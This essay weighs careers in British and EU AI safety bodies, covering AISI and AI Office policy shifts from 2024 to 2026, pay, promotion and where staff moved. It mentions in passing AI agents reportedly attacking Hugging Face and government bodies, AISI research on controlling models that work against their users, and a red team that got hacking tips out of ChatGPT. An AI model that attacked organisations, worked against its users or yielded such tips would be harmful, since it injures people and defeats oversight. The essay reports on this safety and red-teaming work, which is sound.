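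British priorities shifted in January 2025, when ministers adopted the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* to build data centres, use more AI in public services and support British AI companies. The plan lists "global leadership on AI safety and governance" among the country's assets, alongside the AI companies with offices in London. The government was presenting AISI as a reason to invest in Britain, which gave the institute some protection. Policy officials had less protection because the same teams worked on growth and safety, so someone who had joined to write safety rules could easily end up looking for data centre sites.

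In February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 other countries had signed. The British government said that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. The declaration was not binding and contained little about severe risks, though some people took the refusal as a retreat from safety. The refusal probably made little difference to anyone's job, except for the few officials trying to build on the 2023 Bletchley Park summit.

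Three days later, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, but AISI gained a team to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child sexual abuse images, and closer links with the defence and intelligence agencies. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, linked the change to the growth plan. He told MPs that none of the plan's benefits were possible unless the government could mitigate AI's risks, and he stressed national security and crime.

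The change in AISI's priorities removed a good reason to apply for people who wanted to work on discrimination by algorithms, but it mattered very little for those worried about biological attacks or loss of control. *Reflections on AISI*, by the institute's research director, Geoffrey Irving, describes its work on those two subjects. AISI began to study how to control a model that might be working against its users before any developer had such protections in place, so its researchers had to invent defences and then attack them. By the time Irving wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both using monitoring systems of this kind. Irving also shifted more of his own time to alignment, the problem of making a model's aims match what its developers intend, so the institute's new name evidently had not ruled out that work.

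The British government also kept funding AISI. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for the institute in the 2025 spending review, enough for more than three and a half years at £66 million a year. If the government had lost interest in testing frontier models, the review would have been an easy opportunity to cut the institute.

The AI bill did much worse. Ministers put off the consultation that was supposed to come first, and by the summer of 2025 they were talking about a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. When Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, two years after the promise, there was still no bill. An official who joined in 2024 to write it might have had great influence over its definitions, but none of them would have become law by then. An AISI researcher who joined on the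 same day could have spent those two years testing models.

### The turn back in 2026

When Burnham took office, his stated priorities were the cost of living, more power for the regions and the funding of social care, not AI safety (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). He had even needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI, according to Khan (2026, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*).

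Burnham's first weeks showed how quickly an official's work can disappear. He scrapped the government's digital identity scheme, which his predecessor, Keir Starmer, had already made voluntary but was still introducing across public services. He also merged the science and technology department with the business department and moved responsibility for digital policy to the culture department. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) noted that this left open where the Government Digital Service would go. AISI fared better than most in the reorganisation because it moved to the Cabinet Office, which is closer to the Prime Minister.

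Events influenced the shift more than the change of leader did. Over the summer and early autumn, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and reports emerged of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over what he saw as the industry's failure to act responsibly. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes how these events increased the pressure on ministers to legislate. By October, Burnham had promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had a seat in the Cabinet.

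Jade Leung's appointment as Vice-Chair of AISI in September is poor evidence of the same shift. The Cabinet Office announced at the same time that she was giving up two full-time jobs, as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and as AISI's chief technology officer, because of personal circumstances. Her new roles kept her experience available to the government, but she combined them with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government said only that it would appoint a new adviser "in due course". One of the most influential safety posts in Britain was therefore about to fall vacant just as AI was becoming a higher political priority, which was bad for continuity but a rare opportunity for her successor.

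The October funding is much firmer evidence. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) confirms "an additional £120 million investment in the AI Security Institute", for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year to AISI's budget, a rise of 45 per cent. Over two years, it would nearly double the budget.

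Either way, AISI can hire more people, which improves an applicant's chances and makes her less likely to displace someone equally good.

The same package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The lab gives people who worry about engineered pandemics another potential government employer. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice the government's funding. The credits will probably help the lab's research, but they also give ministers another reason to avoid conflict with two companies whose models AISI tests.

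### Is a British law on frontier AI now planned?

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI, and said that independent testing before release should not be required by law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that Reynolds's main reason was that Britain might lose access to the best models. Officials also feared that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American systems.

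Narayan had been a little more open in October. He told an audience at Imperial College London that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but about two weeks earlier, at the Labour Party conference, he had said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). His reasons were that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought he overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would apply only to training in Britain, and the models that worry AISI come from America.

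In his speech at Imperial, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which started with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said Parliament's earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because nobody could enforce them, which showed that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison is also a good argument for a law, since the factory inspectors had one to enforce and AISI doesn't.

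The government's plans are narrower. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the only bill the Prime Minister's Office mentioned when Burnham set out his response to AISI's November letter. The bill brings data centres and managed IT providers under cyber security rules and makes essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October, the Cabinet Office said it would look at using the bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and ministers will set the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry.

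The amendment may reach further than that description suggests. Smith argues that the developer of an AI model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier, which would let the government inspect the developer, make it test its models and penalise it for refusing, wherever it was based. That reading is hard to reconcile with what Reynolds said about compulsory testing. Ministers may want to keep the power for use after an incident, without routinely requiring tests before each release.

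Some evidence supports the fear of losing access. Smith cites research by the nonprofit GovAI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Some of the four-point gap may come from European competition and consumer rules, so the AI Act probably accounts for only part of it. The delays and missed releases are a real disadvantage, but the EU is far from cut off. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and the European figures give his argument some support.

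They are about products on sale, though, so they don't settle the matter for AISI. A company that would never give up its British customers might still stop sharing unreleased models with a government that could punish it for what those models did.

Current policy favours testers, who have more funding and a government anxious to protect their access. It is less good for a lawyer who hoped to write a frontier AI law, though the cyber bill should give her work, since officials will draft its secondary legislation. Britain could have no legal power over OpenAI if "critical supplier" includes only the company that sells a model to a power station, and not the one that trained it.

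### Brussels cuts back, but not on frontier models

The change in the EU's priorities began with worries about its economy. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness at the Commission's request. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States in technology, partly because its own rules were too burdensome. The new Commission, which took office that December, made simpler regulation one of its main aims.

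American pressure pushed in the same direction. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That same day, the Commission adopted a work programme that included plans to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal had been stuck since 2022 and many national governments disliked it, so the withdrawal may not have been the concession that its timing suggested. Commissioner Virkkunen said that the EU was cutting rules for its own competitiveness.

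The directive would have made it easier for people to sue over harm caused by AI. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a company's fault caused the harm, so victims wouldn't have had to prove how an opaque system worked. Supporters hoped that the threat of lawsuits would make developers more careful. Its loss matters less because a separate EU law on defective products now covers software and applies to products sold from December 2026. For the officials who worked on the directive, however, more than two years of effort produced no law.

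The rules for frontier models faced a more direct threat in July 2025, when more than 40 chief executives of European companies asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years, including the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and those duties began to apply on schedule in August.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act. The proposal was part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. Its AI amendments mainly gave companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk uses, because the technical standards they needed were late. The Parliament and the national governments changed some details and agreed on fixed dates.

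| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including frontier models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

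The powers over frontier models took effect as scheduled on the Act's second anniversary, days after the attack on Hugging Face, as Stan noted. The political retreat therefore left the Safety Unit's legal basis intact. The Commission's proposal would even have expanded the AI Office's work to include supervising products, such as chatbots, that companies build on their own general-purpose models. That would give the office more reach, but it could take lawyers away from work on severe risks.

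By contrast, an official who joined a national authority in 2025 to enforce the rules on hiring software lost 16 months of enforcement, a large part of a three-year posting. The omnibus made these jobs less valuable in the short run for anyone who wanted to enforce the Act, though most of the jobs had little to do with frontier safety.

The EU's rules for frontier models were more stable than Britain's plans because they were already law. A British minister can drop a promised bill by never introducing it. The Commission can weaken the text of the AI Act only by proposing a change that the Parliament and a large majority of national governments then approve. Enforcement is less protected, because a Commission that wanted to avoid a fight with Washington could investigate fewer companies without changing the Act. The Safety Unit would then have much less to do, even though it kept the same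 legal powers.

### Is it worth staying through the quiet years?

Sceptics can use this history to argue that a long civil service career is a poor choice for someone who wants to reduce AI risk. An official who joined the British government's AI policy team in July 2024 would within two years have seen its main bill postponed, its priorities rewritten and its department broken up. She would have had no control over any of this, and might have done more good at a nonprofit, where she could have kept working on the same problem whoever was in power.

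The opposing argument is that people already in government can act when political attention returns to AI safety. Ministers who are suddenly worried need a draft or a briefing within days, and they turn to officials they know. Newcomers usually can't join that fast. For example, the AI Office invited applications in July 2026 for posts that start during 2027.

Invented numbers help show when each side is right. Suppose a policy official does ten units of good in a year when ministers care about AI safety and one in a year when they don't. Her friend at a nonprofit does four every year. When ministers start caring again, their interest lasts two years, but the friend spends the first year getting a government job.

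| Quiet years before attention returns | Official's total | Friend's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 18 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | 24 | 30 |

Britain's quiet spell lasted a little under two years, from January 2025 to the autumn of 2026, so on these numbers the official who stayed did about as well as her friend. If ministers had ignored the subject for four years, she would have done better to leave. Nobody could have known in early 2025 how long the spell would last, but there was some reason to expect a short wait, because AI models were improving quickly and stronger models were likely to cause more alarming incidents. An official waiting for ministers to take an interest in land registration would have no similar reason to expect a short wait.

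The calculation matters much less for a tester, whose work is nearly as valuable in quiet years. AISI developed its methods and its relationships with companies while ministers were talking about growth, and it needed both in 2026. Irving noticed that officials who get results with a little freedom tend to be trusted with more. People who join after a crisis begins haven't had time to earn that trust.

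Irving's essay also contains the most direct testimony for already being in government when opportunities arise. He writes that the space for useful action there seemed to shrink after he joined but had recently "expanded enormously", which made him more optimistic about working in government. His view deserves some weight, since he spent about two years at AISI and advised on both research and policy. He also published the essay before Burnham took office, so he wasn't just reacting to a new Prime Minister. He may partly have had in mind AISI's results on Claude Mythos Preview, which he says had spread widely through the British and other governments.

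But the essay was partly a recruitment appeal, and Irving doesn't list the actions that had become possible, saying that much of the work happens behind the scenes. He was also about to leave, for family reasons, to start a nonprofit in California, so even people who believe government has become more useful may not be working there when the best opportunity comes.

His own career also fits the argument poorly. He joined AISI from a company, without first spending quiet years in the civil service, and within days he was checking the wording of the Seoul commitments. His outside expertise got him involved, and he arrived when governments were already paying attention. If most of the people who shaped policy in 2026 came in the same way, that would count heavily against staying. The evidence so far is mixed. Ollie Ilott, who now leads the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, was previously AISI's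 director, so at least one senior person was already in government.

The argument would also be weaker if the insiders had moved on before they were needed. Page found that British officials stayed in a post for about three years on average. At that rate, someone who took a post around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 would have been leaving it when Burnham addressed MPs about AI in November 2026. To still be in place, a generalist would probably have to turn down a promotion or two, or find a series of jobs that all involve AI.

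A third possibility is that attention returns but ministers still decide very little. Burnham has promised a Cabinet committee and an international compact, but his business secretary has ruled out the law that Labour promised in 2024. If nothing binding follows, the officials who waited for attention to return will have taken part in many discussions that produced no binding rules.

The secondary legislation under the cyber bill should be a fair test of the value of policy jobs. If officials who worked on the abandoned AI bill get their old definitions into the new rules, their two quiet years will seem to have been useful preparation. If ministers instead have outside experts draft the rules, as the Commission did with the Code of Practice, a policy official would have been better off becoming one of those experts.

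## What do lower pay and slow promotion cost?

An official who stays in government until ministers care about AI safety again earns a government salary in the meantime, often at a fairly junior grade. How much pay she gives up depends on where she would otherwise have worked. A machine-learning researcher who could have joined an AI company loses hundreds of thousands of pounds, while a policy adviser who would have worked for a charity may lose nothing.

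### What the jobs pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays most of its researchers and engineers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its September 2026 vacancy notice, *Control Red Team*. Other staff earn much less. In July, AISI's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* notice offered £44,620 to £52,090 for a job coordinating research projects.

*More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by Commission staff, puts monthly take-home pay in Brussels at roughly €3,000 to €4,000 for people who stay on at the Commission with a temporary contract, and about €6,000 for new permanent officials. *The EU offers about €6,000 a month and a lifelong job* (Kiorri and Yilmaz, 2026) reports starting salaries of up to €6,758. An experienced engineer in the Safety Unit may start above the usual contract rate, but probably not by much.

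The AISI team in the September notice attacks the monitoring systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely on to catch misbehaving models. Anthropic offers people in London £260,000 to £370,000 to work on closely related problems, according to its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*.

For comparison, The Alan Turing Institute (2026), a research charity, advertised a research engineer post in August at £45,505 to £51,241. In October, its advert *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* offered £96,000 to £115,000 for one of its most senior research posts.

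| Job | Advertised pay | Monthly take-home pay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI strategy and delivery adviser | £44,620–£52,090 | £3,000–£3,400 |
| AISI researcher, Level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £5,000–£5,500 |
| AISI researcher, top level | £145,000 | £7,400 |
| Commission employee on a temporary contract | | €3,000–€4,000 |
| New permanent EU official | Up to €6,758 a month | About €6,000 |
| Anthropic safety researcher, London | £260,000–£370,000 | £12,500–£17,300 |
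| Turing research engineer | £45,505–£51,241 | £3,000–£3,400 |
| Turing distinguished scientist | £96,000–£115,000 | £5,500–£6,200 |

The British take-home figures use the 2026–27 tax rates for England and leave out employees' own pension contributions.

Government pays far less than the AI companies. Even AISI's top level pays £115,000 less than the bottom of Anthropic's range. But an AISI researcher at Level 4 earns nearly twice as much as the Turing's research engineer, and the AISI adviser earns about the same as that engineer. The Turing is an imperfect comparison because most of its work is not on AI safety, and safety nonprofits that recruit from AI companies may pay considerably more. One commenter on the Commission staff's post called permanent EU jobs "extremely well paid compared to standard non-profit jobs".

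AISI can pay its specialists this much because it adds a "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. At Level 4 the base salary is £47,355, and the allowance roughly doubles it. Policy officials in the same grades, without the allowance, probably earn roughly the base salaries, which run from £39,850 to £74,605. 80,000 Hours put median pay several years ago at £33,810 for the grades that graduates enter, £54,460 for the two middle grades and £81,500 for the senior civil service.

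The allowance also makes AISI's pension less generous than it looks. AISI advertises an employer contribution of 28.97 per cent, which is very high by private-sector standards, but pays it only on the base salary. For a researcher whose total pay is £90,000, the contribution is about £13,700 a year, or 15 per cent of that total.

AISI's salary ceiling is £145,000, the same as in 2025, as a notice copied by IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* shows. Since then, the base salary at the top level has risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so the researcher gets a slightly better pension but no more money. In January 2026, Anthropic was offering £250,000 to £270,000, plus shares, for the London post that it now advertises at up to £370,000.

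### The gap over five years

Suppose a researcher has offers from both the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company. AISI would start her on £90,000, the middle of Level 4. That level is realistic because AISI expected to fill a post in its model transparency team at Level 4, or at Level 5 for an exceptional candidate, according to its June 2026 notice *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. The company would pay her £260,000, the bottom of Anthropic's range. Assume neither salary changes for five years, tax stays at 2026–27 rates, and she gets no bonus or shares.

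| | AISI | Company | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | £90,000 | £260,000 | £170,000 |
| Income tax | £23,432 | £103,203 | £79,771 |
| National Insurance | £3,811 | £7,211 | £3,400 |
| Take-home pay per year | £62,757 | £149,586 | £86,829 |
| Take-home pay over five years | £313,787 | £747,932 | £434,145 |

Tax removes almost half of the difference, leaving £434,000, which is still a large deposit on a London home. If AISI promoted her to £110,000 after two years and the company never gave her a raise, the gap would shrink by only about £29,000. AISI's pension contributions would be worth another £69,000 over the five years, less whatever the company put into a pension for her.

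Shares could matter more than everything in the table. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the government. He called the choice "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, $100,000 of stock held since the beginning of 2023 would be worth $22.5 million, ignoring the effect of new shares. Nobody joining an AI company today can count on a similar rise, and the shares could also fall.

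The calculation assumes that she has an offer from the company, but many people who could get into AISI will never get one. Anthropic warns applicants for the London post that it is giving priority to its San Francisco teams, and that they may not hear back unless they are an unusually strong fit. In its autumn 2026 invitation to senior people from other fields, Anthropic says that most of its full-time research jobs require a move to San Francisco. For someone who wants to stay in Britain, the alternative to AISI may be a university or an ordinary software company, in which case the loss would be much smaller.

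Anthropic is inviting professors, company founders and senior engineers to spend six weeks to six months learning to do safety research, and does not require a background in machine learning. The London positions pay at an annual rate of £265,000 to £375,000, according to Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026). A newcomer to the field can therefore earn at nearly twice the rate of AISI's most highly paid researchers while still learning.

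### What would the difference buy?

If the company researcher lived on £62,757 a year, which would have been her take-home pay at AISI, and donated the rest, she could give about £164,000 a year, or £820,000 over five years. That is much more than the £434,000 in the table, because Britain lets employees donate to charity from their pay before income tax.

The donations would support two research engineers on the Turing's pay for the whole five years, if each cost a charity £80,000 a year including tax, pension and office space. They would support one and a quarter researchers on AISI's pay for the same period, if each cost £130,000 a year. Both costs are rough assumptions.

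A researcher who really would donate that much does more good at AISI only if the advantage of her work there over her work at the company is greater than what one or two extra nonprofit researchers could achieve. She might still think it is, for instance because nobody else at AISI could run a particular test, or because the nonprofits she would fund already struggle to find good people.

Very few people live on a third of their salary, though. If she gave away a tenth of her company pay, or £26,000 a year, she would fund about a third of a Turing engineer. If she gave nothing, taking the lower salary would leave her with much less money but wouldn't reduce funding for AI safety. The donation argument is therefore strong only for a handful of committed donors. It doesn't apply at all to a policy adviser whose alternative is a charity job at the same salary.

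### Has pay cost the institutions anyone?

Lower pay and slow promotion probably deter some candidates, but the public evidence is mostly indirect. The Star reported in May 2026 that AISI found recruiting a challenge, and that many of its staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". Low pay clearly doesn't deter everyone, but interviews at AISI's offices miss the candidates who took other jobs because of it. The phrase "tour of duty" also suggests that some of the staff who joined don't intend to stay.

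Before the AI Office in Brussels had hired anyone, *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb '24)* predicted that it would struggle to find the right people because it had to hire very fast while paying about $3,000 a month after tax, well below what technology companies offered. The office did struggle, and by 2025 it had lost at least two people to AISI. An engineer who moved from a typical Commission contract to Level 4 at AISI would have raised her take-home pay by at least half, but the public record doesn't show that the two left for the money.

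Slow hiring may lose as many candidates as low pay. In 2024 AISI took its recruitment problem to the Civil Service Commission, which makes sure the civil service recruits fairly. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AI specialists were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission let AISI appoint a small number of them without the usual open competition, as long as each had technical and behavioural interviews, and expanded the arrangement once it was satisfied with the results. Its willingness to make an exception suggests that AISI was struggling to fill these posts.

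The wider civil service has a longer-running problem with pay. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that only 31.7 per cent of officials, and 25 per cent of those in the Treasury, were satisfied with their pay and benefits in the government's 2024 staff survey. Senior civil servants have fared worst. Their pay is still 24 per cent lower in real terms than in 2010, which the think tank argues makes good people harder to recruit and keep. An AI policy official who waits for a senior post can therefore expect to earn less in real terms than her predecessors did in 2010.

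### How long promotion takes in London

In an estimate that needs updating, 80,000 Hours said that someone who joined a British graduate scheme would take about four years to reach Grade 7, a middle grade in which officials often lead a piece of policy. Reaching the bottom of the senior civil service would take about fifteen years.

The initial four-year period has probably become shorter for many people. Governments held down pay for over a decade, and departments responded by promoting staff sooner and advertising the same work at higher grades. The Institute for Government found that the number of officials in Grades 6 and 7 has risen by 132 per cent since 2010. They now make up 17 per cent of the civil service, up from 7 per cent.

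This "grade inflation" makes the rank less valuable as well as easier to reach. If a department gives the title of Grade 7 to work that a more junior official did in 2010, the new Grade 7 has no more influence than that official had. Promotion to the senior civil service may even have become harder. It grew by only 52 per cent over the same period, so for every senior post there are now about one and a half times as many people in the two grades below as before.

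Conditions for newcomers have also worsened since 2024. The number of people joining the civil service fell by more than 30 per cent in the year to March 2025, and far fewer officials moved between departments, probably because of recruitment freezes. The Cabinet Office, which is now responsible for AISI and AI strategy, planned in 2025 to lose 1,200 staff. There are still jobs, as the policy profession grew by 5.7 per cent in the latest year of data. But a new recruit cannot count on being promoted as fast as people were in 2021, when the middle grades grew by 13 per cent in a year.

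Pay adds to the pressure on generalists to leave AI for other subjects. The Institute for Government found that many officials feel they have to change jobs to get a pay rise. A generalist who wants to work on frontier AI for ten years may have to accept flat pay, or hope that the government extends to generalists the scheme that lets some digital specialists earn more without changing roles.

### Contracts and competitions in Brussels

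Slow promotion may matter less in the Commission if, as its staff say, someone's unit is more important than their rank. Job security is the bigger problem. A contract agent at the AI Office can work for the Commission for at most six years, so someone who starts in mid-2027 will have to leave by mid-2033 unless they find another way to stay.

In February 2026 the EU opened its first general graduate competition for permanent posts since 2019. The reserve list from which its institutions recruit has 1,490 places, up from 147 in 2019. Commission staff hoped that about 5 per cent of applicants would get onto the list if as many people applied as in 2019. Kiorri and Yilmaz expected 50,000 to 60,000 applicants, with fewer than 3 per cent getting a place.

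EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, counted 174,727 applicants, 79,343 of them Italian (*AD5 Graduates*, 2026). About 0.85 per cent of applicants can get onto the list, compared with roughly 0.5 per cent in 2019.

But a place on the list doesn't guarantee a job. The institutions seem to have hired most of the people on the 2019 list, but Kiorri and Yilmaz expect only about 750 of the 1,490 to get permanent posts this time. That is 0.43 per cent of applicants, so a permanent job is no easier to get than in 2019, though the list is ten times longer. The Commission staff guessed that only a third of those on the list would find a post, which would make the odds lower still. Someone who prepares seriously has a better chance than these averages, since many applicants to any competition that is free to enter prepare little or never sit the tests.

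The timing of the EU's general competition is awkward for contract agents. Applications closed on 10 March 2026, before the AI Office advertised its 2027 posts, and the tests only began in the autumn. If the EU waits another seven years to hold the next one, it will open in 2033, when a contract agent who started in 2027 will be close to their time limit. The EU also holds specialist competitions for people with particular degrees and at least three years' experience. These attract fewer candidates, so they are probably the better route for a lawyer or engineer from the Safety Unit.

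### If AI can replace researchers in 2027

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

If they are right, a slow career is a poor bet. A graduate who joins the British civil service in September 2027 would spend at most a few months in a junior post before such AI arrived. On 80,000 Hours' estimate, she would not reach Grade 7 until 2031 or the senior civil service until 2042. People who pass the EU competition might only just have started work when the AI arrived, and the six-year limit on contract agents would hardly matter.

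Pay matters less on this forecast too. The researcher choosing between AISI and a company would lose about £87,000 in take-home pay by the end of 2027, rather than £434,000 over five years. If she joined the company and donated her salary, a charity would have only months to hire somebody and get useful work from them. She should probably go wherever her own work would do the most good that year.

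Officials would still have work to do after AI could replace a top researcher, because governments would have to decide what companies could do with such systems. Those decisions could be the most important of all, but they would probably come faster than promotions do. Officials could also work towards the exception in the forecast, a deliberate slowdown, which governments would probably need to agree on and enforce. If they managed that, a career that began in 2027 would have more time to make a difference.

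Slow promotion matters much less if this kind of AI arrives in 2045. The same graduate would by then have spent eleven years in the middle grades and three in the senior civil service, with time to learn how a bill gets through Parliament and which arguments persuade the Treasury. That experience would justify four years in junior posts. Over such a long period, the main drawbacks are the growing pay gap, the pull towards other subjects and, in Brussels, the need to win a permanent post.

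### Starting near the top

A specialist can avoid much of the wait for promotion. Xander Davies was 25 and leading an AISI red team when The Star described his work in May 2026. After attending Harvard, he had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His team had recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. A generalist his age would typically draft letters and briefings for someone else to approve.

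He isn't the only exception. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was advertising for an engineering lead and a lead for its work on the risks of AI agents, and inviting interest from possible research directors. In its September notice for the control team, AISI said it was "deliberately open on seniority" and would expand the job for anyone with experience of leading researchers. The AI Office also recruits specialists straight into the Safety Unit. For these people the fifteen-year climb is largely irrelevant, even if transformative AI is close.

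This is a good answer to the worry about slow promotion, but only for people with technical skills. The Civil Service Commission allowed AISI to skip open competition because AISI needed technical skills it couldn't find elsewhere in government. That reason doesn't apply to policy generalists, and applicants for AISI's delivery adviser post still have to pass an interview on standard civil service behaviours. Specialist posts also give more say over research and tests than over legislation, which is still the work of officials who have mostly been promoted through the grades.

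The Civil Service Commission describes the exceptions that allow fast entry as a way to bring in rare skills "for a fixed period". A researcher who joins AISI this way may therefore give up a company salary without getting the job security that usually makes up for lower government pay.

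## What do people gain, and where do they go next?

A researcher on a fixed-term government contract will need another job within a few years. The kind of post she takes will strongly affect what she knows by then and who will want to hire her for it.

### What the posts teach, and who values it

Technical staff at AISI leave with work they can show people, and future employers can read the tests and code that are open source. Alex Souly, for example, is on a red team there, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*, her profile from the research training programme MATS, lists tests of unreleased models and of safeguards against misuse. She has also worked on two open-source sets of tests, StrongReject and AgentHarm. Alex Remedios, an AISI engineer, works on Inspect, the institute's open-source software for evaluating models.

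AISI's testers also see unreleased models from several competing companies. Someone on Anthropic's safety team would normally know Anthropic's safeguards very well, and its rivals' only from the outside.

At least one company has listed AISI experience in a job advert. Anthropic's *Technical Policy Lead, Government & Third-Party Safety Partnerships*, advertised until January 2026, involved day-to-day coordination with AISI and its American counterpart. Anthropic wanted someone who understood such organisations from the inside, and gave AISI, METR and Apollo as examples of suitable employers. METR and Apollo test models outside government, so a candidate could get an equivalent credential without becoming an official.

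A policy official in a UK department has less work to show employers. 80,000 Hours thinks civil servants mainly learn to write clearly, master new subjects quickly, work with very different people and, later, manage staff. They also learn what changes a minister's mind, but the evidence of this is usually in confidential advice. Outside employers have to rely on interviews and former colleagues' accounts, which makes contacts especially valuable.

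That record is easier to check inside government. Nate Burnikell spent about ten years in government departments, including the Cabinet Office and the one responsible for "levelling up" poorer regions, before he became AISI's chief strategy officer in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Three months later, he and one other person signed the letter that Andy Burnham quoted to MPs. A decade of general policy experience can therefore lead to a senior safety post.

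Staff in the AI Office learn to supervise companies. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), technology specialists may build and run model evaluations and join investigations. Legal officers may help write guidelines, codes of practice and secondary legislation. Operations specialists track what the Office has requested from each company and point out inconsistencies and missed deadlines, which is a good way to learn how companies deal with a regulator.

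The Commission wants its legal officers to have two or three years' experience in areas such as competition law or product safety, so they have a profession they can go back to. In the job, they would learn how the Commission builds a case against an AI company. Hardly anyone knows this yet, because the enforcement powers are so new. If the Commission opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, law firms, other regulators and the companies themselves will probably want to hire the people who work on them.

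### Where some of them went

Public profiles and announcements make it possible to follow a few careers.

| Person | Before the post | Government post | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Led OpenAI's governance team | AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI | Vice-Chair of AISI, adviser to the AI Taskforce and part-time fellow at Stanford |
| Geoffrey Irving | Led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind | AISI research director, then chief scientist | Starting a nonprofit for alignment research |
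| Tomek Korbak | Worked on honesty training at Anthropic | AISI researcher | OpenAI |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | AI researcher and software engineer | Policy adviser in the UK technology department | Oxford fellow and a vice-chair for the EU Code of Practice |
| Matt Clifford | Chair of ARIA, a British research funding agency | The Prime Minister's adviser on AI | Anthropic |
| Gabriele Mazzini | Worked on a development project in the United States | Commission official and lead author of the AI Act proposal | Research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab |

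Korbak's career is the clearest case of a technical skill carrying over to a new job. At AISI he worked on AI control, the institute's research on models that might work against their users. His MATS profile, *Tomek Korbak*, describes his current job at OpenAI as monitoring AI agents for misalignment, which is much the same problem.

Government probably gave Leung a wider range of work than a company's governance team would have. In the Cabinet Office's announcement that she was stepping down as the Prime Minister's adviser, the AI minister credited her with building AISI, securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing zones for data centres across Britain. Farewell tributes are generous, but the list shows that a top adviser can spend much of their time on things other than safety.

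Irving's job became broader too. At first he spent about 80 per cent of his time on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). By the end he spent 80 per cent of it advising teams across the institute, as he recalls in *Reflections on AISI*. He also came to believe that he had underrated research done outside the companies, and he next founded an organisation to do such research.

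People have moved in both directions between AISI and the AI Office. Transformer reported in 2025 that the Safety Unit had recruited Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI and Simon Möller from Google. It also identified from LinkedIn at least two people, whom it did not name, who had left the AI Office for AISI. Remedios joined a fellowship at Anthropic to do control research on its coding agent while keeping his job at AISI. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director until August 2026, returned to his earlier employer, GCHQ.

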